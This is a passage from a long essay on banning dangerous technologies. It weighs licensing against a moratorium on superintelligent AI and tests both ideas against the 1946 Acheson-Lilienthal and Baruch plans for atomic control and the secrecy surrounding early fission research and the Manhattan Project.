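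The nuclear example also raises a problem for supporters of bans. Korzekwa writes that the slowdown also slowed engineers' learning about how to build plants safely, as well as cheaply. A ban that prevents a field from gaining experience can leave it immature and dangerous if somebody later revives it, which is close to Kurzweil's worry about lost defences.

### What people will admit to

A ban can also make working on a technology shameful, as has happened with biological weapons. Grace argues that people often coordinate to avoid an activity without a treaty, because it has become something respectable people don't do. She notes that countries with very different cultures have barely pursued cloning or genetically altering humans, without explicitly agreeing not to.

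The effect reaches companies too. Korzekwa imagines Pfizer defying the FDA and medical ethics by deliberately infecting volunteers with covid to test its vaccine. He doubts that a fine would have been the worst consequence, because the company would have lost its standing among doctors and might not have survived.

Climate scientists and activist groups similarly managed to effectively prevent research on geoengineering for years, although Korzekwa puts geoengineering's possible benefits at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year, for a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion. Then the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, and within two years the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold. A norm that rests on the opinion of a small profession can evidently collapse quickly. This norm also relied on a circular argument, because opponents of experiments said that nobody had shown geoengineering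 to be safe, and nobody could show that without experiments.

Shame may also change what people say without changing what they do, as the Soviet germ weapons programme showed. Joy's code of conduct partly addresses this, because a scientist who thinks the work is shameful may report it.

The protection whistleblowers provide depends on the size of the project. If each staff member has an independent 2 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, a team of five has about a 90 percent chance of getting through the year without a leak, while a team of a hundred has about a 13 percent chance. Whistleblowers are therefore a real obstacle to a large programme in a country where people can speak safely, but they would be much less use against the small groups that Joy feared. Organisers can also recruit people who approve of the work, and a police state can frighten the rest into silence.

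### When there is nothing safe to license

Oversight only makes sense if an inspector could approve something. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that nobody knows how to build a safe superintelligence, so there is nothing to approve. *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely* compares an international AI project to an international collaboration of alchemists, who still could not turn lead into gold by working together. Yudkowsky and Soares want humanity to build smarter-than-human AI eventually, so strictly speaking they are asking for a moratorium, though possibly one lasting decades.

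*Can a technology really be stopped?* proposes banning only the part of the AI field where it argues effective oversight is impossible. People could keep existing chatbots, and the paper supports exceptions for medical AI under adequate oversight.

This argument depends on a premise that many experts don't hold in so strong a form. Grace reported in 2022 that the median machine-learning researcher in a survey put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5 to 10 percent. That is alarming, but it suggests that most respondents expected someone to find a tolerably safe way to build AI.

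Someone who accepts the premise might still prefer a licensing system with a very high standard. If nobody could meet the standard, the system would amount to a ban until the science improved. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the institution would drift towards approval, because its leaders would hear promises of cures and riches year after year and would have to keep refusing. They cite the operators at Chernobyl, who went ahead with a dangerous test after several failed attempts, and the managers at NASA, who launched the space shuttle *Challenger* after repeated delays.

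Both examples are about people whose job was to run the machine, and a regulator that builds nothing has different incentives. Korzekwa observes that such regulators take the blame when something they approve goes wrong but get little credit when it goes well, so they tend to refuse approval. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves complain that the FDA kills more people by delaying good drugs than it saves by blocking bad ones. Their fear of drift is much more convincing for an agency that develops AI than for one that only licenses it.

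Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, bases his case for prohibition on the interests of states. In *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* (2026), published by the London defence think tank RUSI, he writes that there is no technical means in sight of controlling AI systems more intelligent than people. He argues that no state has an interest in anyone building a technology that nobody can control and that would strip every state of its sovereignty. He wants Britain to ban superintelligence at home first and then build a coalition for a global ban.

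A simple game from Grace shows when this is true. Two states each choose whether to build the technology. Building uses up one unit, and a state that builds alone takes ten units from the other. But if either builds, there is a probability p of a disaster in which both lose ten units.

If the rival holds back, building brings an expected 9 − 20p units, which is a gain only when p is below 45 percent. If the rival builds, holding back means losing ten units for certain, either in the disaster or to the rival. Building as well means an expected loss of 1 + 10p units, which is smaller whenever p is below 90 percent.

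| Chance of disaster if anyone builds | Best choice if the rival holds back | Best choice if the rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Below 45% | Build | Build |
| 45% to 90% | Hold back | Build |
| Above 90% | Hold back | Hold back |

Grace made up the payoffs, and extinction is obviously far worse than losing ten units. Counting it as a loss of 1,000 brings the 45 percent threshold down to about 1 percent. The 90 percent threshold doesn't move, because in this game the rival's project has already created the danger and a second one adds nothing to it. (In reality a second project probably would add some, which strengthens the case for holding back.)

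So Browne is right about a world in which other states hold back, where even a small chance of disaster makes building the technology a bad choice. But once a rival has started, a state will stay out only if it is nearly certain of disaster. One government that believes it can control the technology could therefore restart the race, and Carlsmith warns that such a government might not want a mutual slowdown at all. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the major powers could make it clear to such a government that they would treat any attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to their own survival.

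## The 1946 case for supervised development instead of a ban

A government that expects a rival to build a weapon has a reason to build one too, even if both have signed a treaty banning it. In early 1946, five consultants to the US State Department based their case against simply outlawing the atomic bomb mainly on this problem. Their plan is usually called *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, after Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, who chaired the committee that appointed the consultants, and David Lilienthal, who led them.

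Lilienthal ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public electricity and development agency. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer had directed Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* identifies him as the plan's main author. The other three were executives: Chester Barnard of New Jersey Bell Telephone, Charles Thomas of the chemical company Monsanto and Harry Winne of General Electric.

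The United States had already promised to seek international control of atomic energy, so nobody asked the consultants whether it should be controlled. The United Nations was setting up a commission to discuss the matter, and Acheson's committee needed a plan for the American representative to take there. Over seven weeks the consultants toured Los Alamos and the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, with full access to the Manhattan Project's information and staff. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) wrote in their plan, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, that they had expected only to list some alternatives and their weaknesses, but they agreed on a single scheme.

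The consultants took three premises from a November 1945 declaration by the United States, Britain and Canada. Atomic bombs were more destructive than any earlier weapon, there was no adequate military defence against them, and no country could keep a monopoly on them. Kurzweil's main reason for expecting a ban to do harm is that it would deprive the world of defences. Nobody knew how to build a defence against atomic bombs, so the consultants needed other reasons to think a ban would fail.

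### Outlawing the bomb and sending inspectors

After Hiroshima, many people at first thought nations should outlaw the bomb. The consultants began with this idea too. They imagined a treaty that let each nation build reactors for heat and power but not bombs, with international inspectors to check compliance.

The first difficulty with a ban was that peaceful and military work share much more than the ore. A reactor that produces heat can also produce plutonium, which can be used as fuel or as the explosive in a bomb. A nation could therefore do nearly everything needed for a bomb without breaking its promise not to build one, and inspectors would have to judge what it intended to do next.

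That kind of inspection would take many people. The consultants cited an estimate of 300 inspectors for a single diffusion plant, which enriches uranium by forcing it as a gas through porous barriers. These inspectors would check the accounts and measuring instruments and question employees of every rank. Others would track where scientists, and probably even students, were working. No single checkpoint was reliable enough, so every stage from the ore to the weapon would need some control.

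The consultants gave no calculation for the figure of 300, and determined governments could presumably have paid for several thousand inspectors. The consultants were more worried that inspectors would harm relations between countries. Foreigners with special privileges would be asking questions in mines and factories and learning industrial secrets. Barnard and colleagues expected Americans to find this as obnoxious as anyone else. Every inspection would also be a sign to the host nation that others doubted its word.

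The consultants also doubted that able scientists would take the job. Policing and auditing would offer "a motive pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task", and might attract the sort of man who had joined the "prohibition squads in years past", the agents who enforced America's ban on alcohol between 1920 and 1933. This comparison is more of a jibe than an argument, since the consultants offered no evidence about those agents, and governments manage to recruit tax auditors. But they were probably right that recruitment would be hard, because a good physicist in 1946 had far more interesting things to do than auditing another country's work.

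An agency that only polices would also fall behind the technology and not know what to look for. The separation plants at Oak Ridge were enormous and used huge amounts of power. The consultants thought such plants would probably always be that way, but they pointed out that no law of nature required it. If someone invented a small, efficient method, inspectors trained to look for giant buildings could miss it, and the inventors would have every reason not to tell them.

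### Suspicion as a motive

The consultants explained why inspectors might miss a violation, and also why a nation that had signed in good faith might commit one. If it suspected that another nation was secretly building bombs, fear would give it a strong incentive to start a secret programme of its own.

Suppose two nations would both prefer a world without atomic bombs, but each will start a secret bomb programme if it thinks there is more than a 20 percent chance that the other has one (the numbers here are invented). Neither has a programme, but inspectors can be only 70 percent sure of this because the reactors they inspect could serve civilian or military purposes. That leaves each nation with a 30 percent suspicion of the other, so both start building. If the inspectors could be 90 percent sure, the suspicion would fall to 10 percent and neither nation would start.

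The consultants feared that a ban nobody could verify would lead even nations that were willing to obey it to break it, while Kurzweil and Merkle worried about people who would never have obeyed a ban.

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* warned that if nations could keep their reactors but were forbidden to use them to make material for bombs, the very existence of the prohibition "would tend to stimulate and encourage surreptitious evasions". People who think that bans backfire could quote this warning, but the report blamed the danger on letting nations keep the reactors. Its remedy was a broader ban, which would forbid nations to have such reactors at all.

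### Six tests for a plan

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* lists six requirements for any system of control:

1. It must reduce the job of enforcement to a manageable size.
2. It must give clear and reliable warning of a move towards atomic war, early enough for other nations to act.
3. It must provide security if it works, and if it collapses it must leave "any nation such as the United States" relatively secure compared with others.
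4. It must not be wholly negative and police-like, but must also develop the benefits of atomic energy.
5. It must be flexible enough to cope with new dangers as the field changes.
6. It must involve international action and minimise rivalry between nations in the dangerous work.

These tests are not neutral. A plain ban fails the fourth by definition, because it develops nothing. The consultants included that test because they thought inspectors who did no research would be ignorant and bored, but this is a disputable claim about how to achieve security. The third test obviously favors the United States. Its rivals would notice that a plan leaving the United States well placed after a collapse would leave them badly placed.

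The second test shaped the plan most. Treaties usually fail slowly and ambiguously, with one side alleging violations and the other denying them. The consultants wanted any violation to be so obvious that governments would not spend a year arguing about whether it had happened.

### The Atomic Development Authority

The consultants thought a fact about physics made this possible. Uranium was the only natural substance that could sustain a chain reaction. Thorium, a more abundant metal, could be turned into an explosive, but only with a substantial amount of uranium to start the process. They believed rich ores of both occurred only under special geological conditions, so whoever controlled these ores could control the whole field.

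The proposed Atomic Development Authority would belong to the United Nations and recruit its staff from many countries. It would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium and run the mines and refineries. It would also operate all uranium enrichment plants and all reactors that made plutonium, and only the Authority would be allowed to study atomic explosives.

The consultants called an activity dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb, or could do so with small changes. These problems were getting the raw materials, turning them into plutonium or enriched uranium, and making the weapon. Nations and companies could do everything else, some of it under licence. Hospitals could use radioactive tracers, which let doctors follow a substance through the body, and universities could run small research reactors. Eventually, private companies could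 run power reactors on fuel leased from the Authority. The consultants estimated that for every kilowatt these reactors produced, the Authority's own reactors would have to produce about one more in making the fuel, so about half of all atomic power would be an international monopoly.

The plan centred on a ban on mining by anyone but the Authority. Opening an unauthorised mine would itself be a "red light", so nobody would have to wait for evidence that the ore was going into bombs. So would building a plutonium reactor or interfering with one of the Authority's.

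Suppose nations run 100 uranium mines under a treaty that allows only peaceful use, and one mine secretly supplies a bomb programme. Inspectors have a 90 percent chance of raising an alarm at the guilty mine and a 5 percent chance of raising a false one at each innocent mine. On average they raise about six alarms, and only about 15 percent of alarms point to the guilty mine. No government would risk a war on those odds, and the guilty one could plausibly blame the inspectors' frequent mistakes. If the Authority instead owns all 100 mines and somebody finds a hundred and first, that mine is itself a violation, because only the Authority may run mines.

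To find suspicious sites, the consultants relied partly on the Authority's geologists, who would know where to look because they would survey the world for ore. If the Authority had no right to enter a site it suspected, it might take its evidence to an international court, which could request access. This power was weak because the host government could refuse, though a refusal would itself be informative.

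The consultants relied more on the number of steps needed to build a bomb. A violator would need a mine, a refinery, a reactor or enrichment plant, often a chemical plant to extract the plutonium, and a weapons laboratory. If there are five such stages and outsiders have an independent 40 percent chance of noticing each one, the chance that they notice at least one is 1 − 0.6^5, or about 92 percent. The consultants concluded that a secret programme big enough to be a threat "should be impossible to hide".

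The consultants were less confident earlier in the same document, where they wrote that they were not claiming such a vast effort would be impossible to conceal, only that measures could reduce the danger. This more cautious statement is easier to defend because the five stages are not really independent. A police state that can seal off one region can put all of them inside it. If they are hidden or discovered together, the chance of detecting any of them is back to 40 percent. The consultants had also just spent weeks touring plants that their own country had kept secret during the war.

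### What the Authority added to the ban

This plan's ban is stricter than the treaty the consultants rejected, which would have let every nation mine uranium and make plutonium. Because the plan combined that ban with supervised development, one can ask how much each contributed.

The consultants had heard of a more drastic proposal to "bury the whole idea" and make any further work on atomic energy illegal. This would have been relinquishment in Joy's sense. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* concedes that if atomic energy could do nothing but kill, the incentive to prohibit it completely "might be very great". But the consultants expected it to provide electricity, new tools for research and perhaps treatments for cancer. They also thought that any attempt to suppress human curiosity was bound to fail, and that enforcing a total ban would need "an army of inspectors roaming the earth".

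The point about the army of inspectors is hard to reconcile with the 1946 report's own reasoning. If nobody may mine uranium, any mine is a clear warning, just as any mine not run by the Authority would be under the report's plan. With no lawful mines or reactors to audit, inspectors could put all their effort into searching for illegal ones. The warning is clear because mining is banned, and it would be at least as clear without the Authority.

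Supervised development would mainly have given the Authority more knowledge and nations more reason to consent. The Authority's engineers would run reactors every day, so they would know what a hidden one needed. They would visit national laboratories to give advice, and would learn more that way than an inspector would. The consultants wanted the Authority to study bomb design for a similar reason, because they thought ignorance of what was possible was itself dangerous. Nations that hoped for cheap electricity had some reason to join, which a total ban would not have given them.

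Despite these advantages, supervised development carries a risk that a total ban avoids. The Authority would have had plutonium plants and stockpiles in many countries, and any of those countries might seize the ones on its soil. The consultants admitted that a United Nations guard could be "little more than a token". They relied instead on a balance between nations, spreading the plants so that if one nation seized those on its soil, others could seize theirs. Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), the text of the speech that presented the American proposal, estimates that a country starting from nothing might need several years to make a bomb. Once the basic knowledge was common and the Authority had plants in several countries, a government that seized one might need only twelve months, or less if it had prepared in secret.

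The plan would probably have made a secret programme easier to recognise, but it would also have shortened the time a country needed to build a bomb after openly breaking the agreement. Whether this was a good trade depends on which danger was greater. The consultants considered surprise the main danger, and they preferred a year's clear warning to several years of uncertainty.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report relied on "denaturing" to reduce the risk from licensed power reactors. This meant adulterating the fuel so that nobody could use it in a bomb without difficult purification. The report estimated that a nation that diverted fuel from one such reactor would need two or three years to make a few weapons. In *The Baruch Plan*, a study of the negotiations written for the US Congress, Wu (1972) noted that after 25 years nobody had demonstrated denaturing in practice. Without denaturing, the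 Authority would have had to keep more of the industry to itself, and nations would have had less to gain from joining.

### How Baruch changed the plan

On 18 March 1946 President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to represent the United States on the UN commission. Baruch resented the publication of the consultants' plan because he did not want to be a "messenger boy" for other people's policy. He presented his own version on 14 June.

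Baruch kept the Authority and the idea that any dangerous plant outside its control would be a clear warning sign. He also agreed that outlawing the bomb would not be enough. But he added swift and certain punishment for nations that made a bomb, seized one of the Authority's plants or obstructed its work. Under the UN Charter, each of the five great powers could veto such a punishment. Baruch wanted them to give up the veto in atomic matters, so that no power could protect itself after breaking the agreement.

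Baruch had a sound point that a warning is of little use if the offender can forbid anyone to act on it. But a veto in the Security Council could not physically stop other countries from responding on their own, and the consultants' second test had allowed for nations to act "alone or in concert". Baruch was asking the Soviet Union to make a large concession so that its rivals could lawfully respond in a way they might have done anyway. According to Time's *International Faces to the Sun*, delegates who applauded his speech privately called the veto clause "unrealistic".

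Baruch's other main change, to raw materials, attracted less attention but bears more directly on the central device. Mining companies lobbied him against international ownership, and Fred Searls, a mining engineer on his staff, doubted that the Authority could manage every source of ore. Baruch therefore asked only for the Authority's "dominion" over uranium and thorium, with the form of control varying from place to place. Wu explains that nations could have kept their mines, subject to the Authority's controls, while the Authority owned whatever uranium they produced.

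An unlicensed mine would still have been a warning sign, but somebody would have had to check that licensed mines sent all their ore to the Authority. The consultants had tried to eliminate that kind of auditing. Searls may well have been right about the practical difficulties. Wu adds that prospectors later found uranium where nobody had expected it in 1946, so even the original plan would have had to cover a much larger area than its designers thought.

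### The Soviet proposal to prohibit first

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, proposed almost the reverse to the commission. Nations would first sign a convention banning the production and use of atomic weapons, and destroy all existing ones within three months. Each would pass laws to punish violators. A committee would then work out how to make sure everyone complied.

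| | The consultants' plan | Baruch's plan | The Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who mines uranium | The Authority | Nations or the Authority, under its control | Nations |
| Who runs plutonium reactors | The Authority | The Authority | Nations |
| When the United States gives up its bombs | At a stage to be negotiated | Once controls and punishments are working | Within three months |
| How violators are dealt with | Other nations act on the warning | Punishment without a veto | National laws, and the veto stays |

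Only the United States had atomic bombs in June 1946, so it alone would have had to destroy any, and it would have had to do so before countries had agreed how to check on one another. The consultants had rejected a plain ban even with inspectors, and this one would have had none, at least at first.

The sequence the Americans proposed was just as uncomfortable for the Soviet Union. Under the consultants' plan, the Authority would first survey and take control of the world's ore, so foreign geologists would travel through Soviet territory while American factories might still be making bombs. The consultants assured their own government that if the plan collapsed at any point in this transition, the United States would be "in a favorable position". A Soviet official who read that could fairly conclude that his own country would be at a disadvantage.

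Giving inspectors access would also have been a much greater sacrifice for the Soviet Union than for the United States. Wu quotes a historian's view that the Soviet government regarded Western ignorance of its postwar weakness as one of its greatest diplomatic assets. An international survey would have revealed much of that weakness even if it found no illegal mines. American officials had also noticed that inspection could expose the Soviet Union to outsiders. John McCloy, a member of Acheson's committee, suggested that the plan might help open up Soviet society, but Acheson told him that atomic control could not settle such basic political differences.

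### How the talks failed

In July 1946 Gromyko told the commission that his government could not accept the American proposals in whole or in part. He said that inspection was incompatible with state sovereignty, and he later called international ownership "thoroughly vicious". Baruch's staff had hoped that the Soviet Union might accept inspection more easily than ownership, but Acheson had warned them that it would not.

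The Soviet position shifted a little. Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a scientific adviser to the delegation, warned Moscow in October that it appeared to oppose verification altogether. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, the foreign minister Vyacheslav Molotov then proposed permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council's system, and Stalin approved it on 9 November. The proposal met part of the American complaint, but the Soviet Union would have kept its veto in the Council, and nations would have kept their reactors.

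At the end of December, ten members of the commission voted for a report based largely on the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Security Council could not adopt it over a Soviet veto and sent the matter back, and two more reports followed. Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* records that a November 1948 draft directive for the Soviet delegation still described quotas for atomic production as useless without a prohibition of the weapons. By the time the General Assembly suspended the talks in November 1949, the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb.

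Baruch's veto clause gave Gromyko an easy target, but a milder plan would probably have failed too, though with less acrimony. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, seven months before the consultants finished their work. Gromyko wrote some forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up American weapons either. Gromyko had reasons to make failure look inevitable, because he had rejected the plan himself. Still, the timing of the Soviet programme supports his account, as does Truman's refusal to part with American bombs without guarantees that the Soviet Union could not build any.

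### A plan that nobody tried

The talks failed and the Authority never opened a mine, so we don't know whether its warnings would have worked. The failure doesn't favour a plain ban either, because governments also did not adopt the Soviet proposal. No prohibition was in force when Stalin started his programme, so the talks are not an example of a ban driving work underground. They are consistent with the consultants' claim that fear of a rival is motive enough.

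The failure does count against one part of their reasoning. They separated whether a plan could work from whether nations would accept it, wrote that the order and timing of the steps would affect only acceptance, and left both to the negotiators. But much of the disagreement between the two sides was about the order of the steps. That order also affected security, because it determined which side would be exposed if the other cheated halfway.

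The plan was also circular. It was meant to make nations safe by ending their rivalry over uranium and plutonium, but to set it up, rivals first had to trust each other enough to hand over their mines and admit foreign surveyors. Nations with that much trust would have had less need of the Authority. The consultants hoped to solve this by moving in stages, with each success building confidence for the next. That might have worked between countries that were merely wary of each other, but in 1946 the Soviet Union was already racing to build the bomb, and the United States was not willing to give up its lead until the race was safely over.

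The Acheson-Lilienthal Report's argument against inspectors has held up better than its plan, but the report stated it too strongly. It found "no prospect of security" in agreements that left dangerous work in national hands and relied on inspection. The talks never tested that claim, but the later non-proliferation system did, because it let nations keep their reactors and sent inspectors to watch them.

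## What the Manhattan Project shows about bans and secrecy

The American government kept the Manhattan Project, one of the largest industrial projects in history, secret for most of the war. When consultants toured its uranium plants at Oak Ridge in 1946, the public had known about them for only about six months. Critics of bans often cite this secrecy. They argue that if a state could hide something that big, outlawing a dangerous technology will only lead people to hide their work on it.

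This argument claims both that a state can hide a very large project and that a ban would cause states to do so. The Manhattan Project is fair evidence for the first claim. But nobody had banned the atomic bomb, so the project can't directly show what a ban would cause. The closest thing to a ban was an attempt by physicists to keep certain results out of print.

### The attempt to keep fission quiet

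Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany when Hitler took power, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. If an atom struck by one neutron released two, these could strike two other atoms, and the reaction would multiply and give off enormous energy. He knew of no atom that behaved this way, but he patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he suggested that physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. Leading British physicists thought his reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the versions he then had in mind.

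At the end of 1938, chemists in Germany discovered fission, the splitting of a uranium atom by a neutron. Szilard, by then in New York, realised that uranium might sustain a chain reaction. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep the subject quiet, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" He put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10 percent, which he called remote. Their colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10 percent isn't remote if people may die of it.

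Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), used letters and interviews to reconstruct what happened next. On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose laboratory in Paris was one of the few that could test whether fission released neutrons. He warned that a chain reaction might lead to extremely dangerous bombs, and said he would cable if physicists in New York agreed on any steps to prevent publication. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot that he was working on fission but did not mention secrecy, so the French had good reason to think he would publish first if they waited. No cable came, and in March they published their discovery that fission releases neutrons.

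Physicists at Columbia had found the same thing independently. That week German troops occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, urged Fermi to withhold the results. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he agreed to follow the majority and asked the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, to delay printing.

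On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, a friend of one of Joliot's collaborators, cabled Paris with a plan. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would not print them until it was clear that publication would do no harm. In the meantime, laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised their support, and a rival group in Washington agreed to hold back its papers. Even Niels Bohr, who doubted that physicists could keep important results from military experts, went along.

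About a week later Joliot cabled that his opinion was "to publish now". He believed in the international fellowship of scientists, and he wanted to develop nuclear power, for which he might not get money if others published first. He and his collaborators thought a bomb was many years away. They also doubted that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact when, as far as they knew, its only promoters were two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. Weart thinks they might have found it more plausible if Fermi or Bohr had written to them. They had also read an American news report that wrongly implied the Washington group had already announced their discovery.

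Columbia then gave up as well, partly because of another mistake. Rabi had learned that a physicist in Illinois knew about the unpublished results, and concluded that they had leaked. In fact, Szilard himself had told the physicist and sworn him to secrecy.

On 22 April *Nature* published the French estimate that each fission released between three and four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). This convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government. In Germany, one physicist wrote to the education ministry and two scientists wrote to the War Office. In this case, open publication led to a hidden weapons project. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) describes a secret German meeting on fission a week after the paper appeared, and a secret War Office project immediately afterwards.

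### Why physicists agreed a year later

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission, but those in the still-neutral United States mostly carried on. In February 1940, Szilard withheld his own paper on how a reactor made of uranium and carbon might work. He also used the paper as a threat, and Einstein warned in a letter for the White House that it would be published unless it was held up.

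Government officials showed little interest in censorship. At a meeting in April 1940, an admiral suggested that the scientists impose on themselves whatever secrecy they thought necessary. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed a system much like this, in which a committee of scientists would read sensitive papers before American journals printed them. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American account of the project, dates his proposal to April 1940, while Weart puts it around the beginning of June. The committee took shape between those dates, which may explain the difference.

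Censorship came slightly too late to stop one important paper. On 15 June, two physicists who hadn't seen the connection with bombs published their discovery of neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium, in the *Physical Review*. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Within a few weeks, according to Weart, Breit had imposed total censorship on American fission research. Glenn Seaborg's group at Berkeley submitted its discovery of plutonium the following winter, but the details stayed out of print until after the war, according to a review in Inference.

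Breit succeeded where the 1939 plan had failed partly because he needed far fewer people to agree. Suppose the 1939 plan depended on ten laboratories, each with an independent 90 percent chance of keeping quiet. The chance that all ten would do so is about 35 percent. In 1940 the other countries that had joined that plan were at war or under occupation, and Breit needed only the editors of American journals. He was also a member of the National Academy of Sciences and had the backing of one of its committees, so nobody could dismiss him as a refugee with an odd idea. His promise to eventually publish papers with their original dates can't explain the difference, because the 1939 plan had protected credit in much the same way.

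The danger had also become much more obvious. German troops were chasing the remains of the French army when Ernest Lawrence, head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. The arrangement remained voluntary, and it soon covered few papers because most American physicists joined war work and stopped submitting them.

Szilard and Breit showed that scientists can withhold dangerous results without a law requiring it. They wanted fission research to continue in friendly countries without helping Germany, so they tried to keep the work secret, not to stop it.

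### What the silence cost Germany

The censored paper most likely to have mattered is Fermi's measurement of carbon. A reactor running on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they split more atoms. The moderator itself must absorb very few neutrons. In the spring of 1940, Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that graphite, a form of carbon, absorbed few enough. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, who ran the physics department, persuaded him to keep it secret.

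In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen tested graphite in Germany and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. According to *Piles of piles* (2020), Bothe found that neutrons diffused about 35 centimetres through his graphite, when the correct value was about 50. German physicists dropped graphite and relied on heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen and was extremely scarce. Their main source was a plant in Norway, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Weart suggested that if Fermi had published his graphite results, the course of the war "might conceivably have been changed".

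Historians now have good reasons to doubt this. *Myths of nuclear graphite in World War II, with original translations* (2025) argues that Bothe was right about the graphite he had. It contained more boron, which strongly absorbs neutrons, than any graphite Fermi considered. American manufacturers had exceptionally pure petroleum coke, which German manufacturers lacked. According to the 2024 preprint of the same paper, the story of Bothe's blunder goes back to Werner Heisenberg, a leader of the German project, who blamed the experiment after the war. The historian Mark Walker has shown that Heisenberg's claims about the project need more scrutiny than they often received.

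The Germans could still have learned from Fermi's paper that sufficiently pure graphite would work, and a government that badly wanted a reactor might then have found a way to purify some. But German physicists would have had to notice the paper. Ord points out that Soviet scientists published graphite's good qualities in the *Physical Review* in 1940, and that the countries with the most to gain seem to have missed it.

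Withholding another paper probably hindered Germany even less. In May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton worked out that a reactor should produce a new element suitable for bombs, and Szilard persuaded him not to publish. German scientists had the same idea by July. The Soviet Union got the idea only in 1943, from spies, even though the neptunium paper had been in print for nearly three years. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports that Grace's 2015 study of Szilard's efforts found at best limited or ambiguous success.

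### A secret project with no ban behind it

No law or treaty forbade a country from developing an atomic bomb before or during the war. Fission had been discovered less than a year before the war began, and the public debate over outlawing the bomb started only after Hiroshima. The scientists who built the bomb were working for their government, with the president's approval.

The scientists and officials behind the Manhattan Project kept it secret because they feared Germany, which was reasonable at first. By October 1939, according to Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*, scientists at numerous German universities were studying chain reactions and bombs. The historian Alex Wellerstein told Grace in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* that individual physicists censored themselves first, then the journals did, then civilian officials took charge, and by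 1943 the Army had imposed military secrecy. Most of the people who set up these arrangements expected them to end soon after the war.

The Manhattan Project stayed small for a surprisingly long time. The government spent only $15 million on it in the first three years, and more than a hundred times as much after General Leslie Groves took over in September 1942. Ord puts the total up to the end of the war at $1.83 billion, or about $30 billion in 2016 money. Oak Ridge, which enriched uranium, accounted for 60 percent of the cost, Hanford, which made plutonium, for 20 percent, and the laboratory at Los Alamos for only 4 percent. The project employed about 125,000 people at its peak in June 1944. Many left because working conditions were bad, so about half a million people worked on it in total.

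But the war helped to hide the project, which cost no more than nine days of American war spending, or about 1/162 of the total. Military construction was going on all over the country, and people were used to not asking about it. Groves could also get materials ahead of almost everyone else. If a peacetime military budget were a twentieth the size of that war spending, a similar project would take up about an eighth of it, and legislators would probably ask why. A government secretly breaking a ban in peacetime would lack most of this cover.

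### Who knew about it

The secret held best against the public, including the project's own workers, many of whom didn't know they were making a bomb. It also seems to have held against Germany and Japan, whose spies apparently accomplished little, but it didn't hold against the Soviet Union.

The censorship itself gave the Soviets a clue about the American bomb project. Ord writes that in 1940 they realised the United States must be working on a bomb, because prominent physicists and chemists had disappeared from the journals. In the better-known account, Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist, looked for recent papers on fission in 1942, found almost nothing and wrote to Stalin. Both accounts can be true, because the papers stopped in mid-1940 and anyone who looked after that could have noticed.

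But the missing papers were much weaker evidence in 1940 than in 1942. In November 1940 the reorganised American uranium committee signed its first contract, for $40,000, to study whether a chain reaction was possible. Nobody had yet decided to build a bomb. A Soviet reader who inferred a bomb project then would have been guessing, although the guess would have been right by 1942. An inspector relying on this kind of clue would have to expect false alarms, because scientists also stop publishing when they join a radar project.

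Spies provided much better information. John Cairncross, who worked for a British minister, sent Moscow a summary of Britain's research in September 1941. By early 1942 the Soviets knew that Britain, the United States and Germany were all working on the bomb, months before Groves took charge of the American project. In 1943 a still-unidentified physicist passed on summaries of 237 secret American papers. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist with the British team at Los Alamos, supplied detailed plans of the plutonium bomb. One Soviet official later estimated the total at 10,000 typed pages. Ord reports a common estimate that spying saved the Soviet programme one to two years.

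The first release of the Smyth Report, the official history of the Manhattan Project, in August 1945 included a sentence about reactor poisoning, in which waste products slow or stop the chain reaction. The censors removed it from the next release. Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line, found the missing sentence and realised that it must be important.

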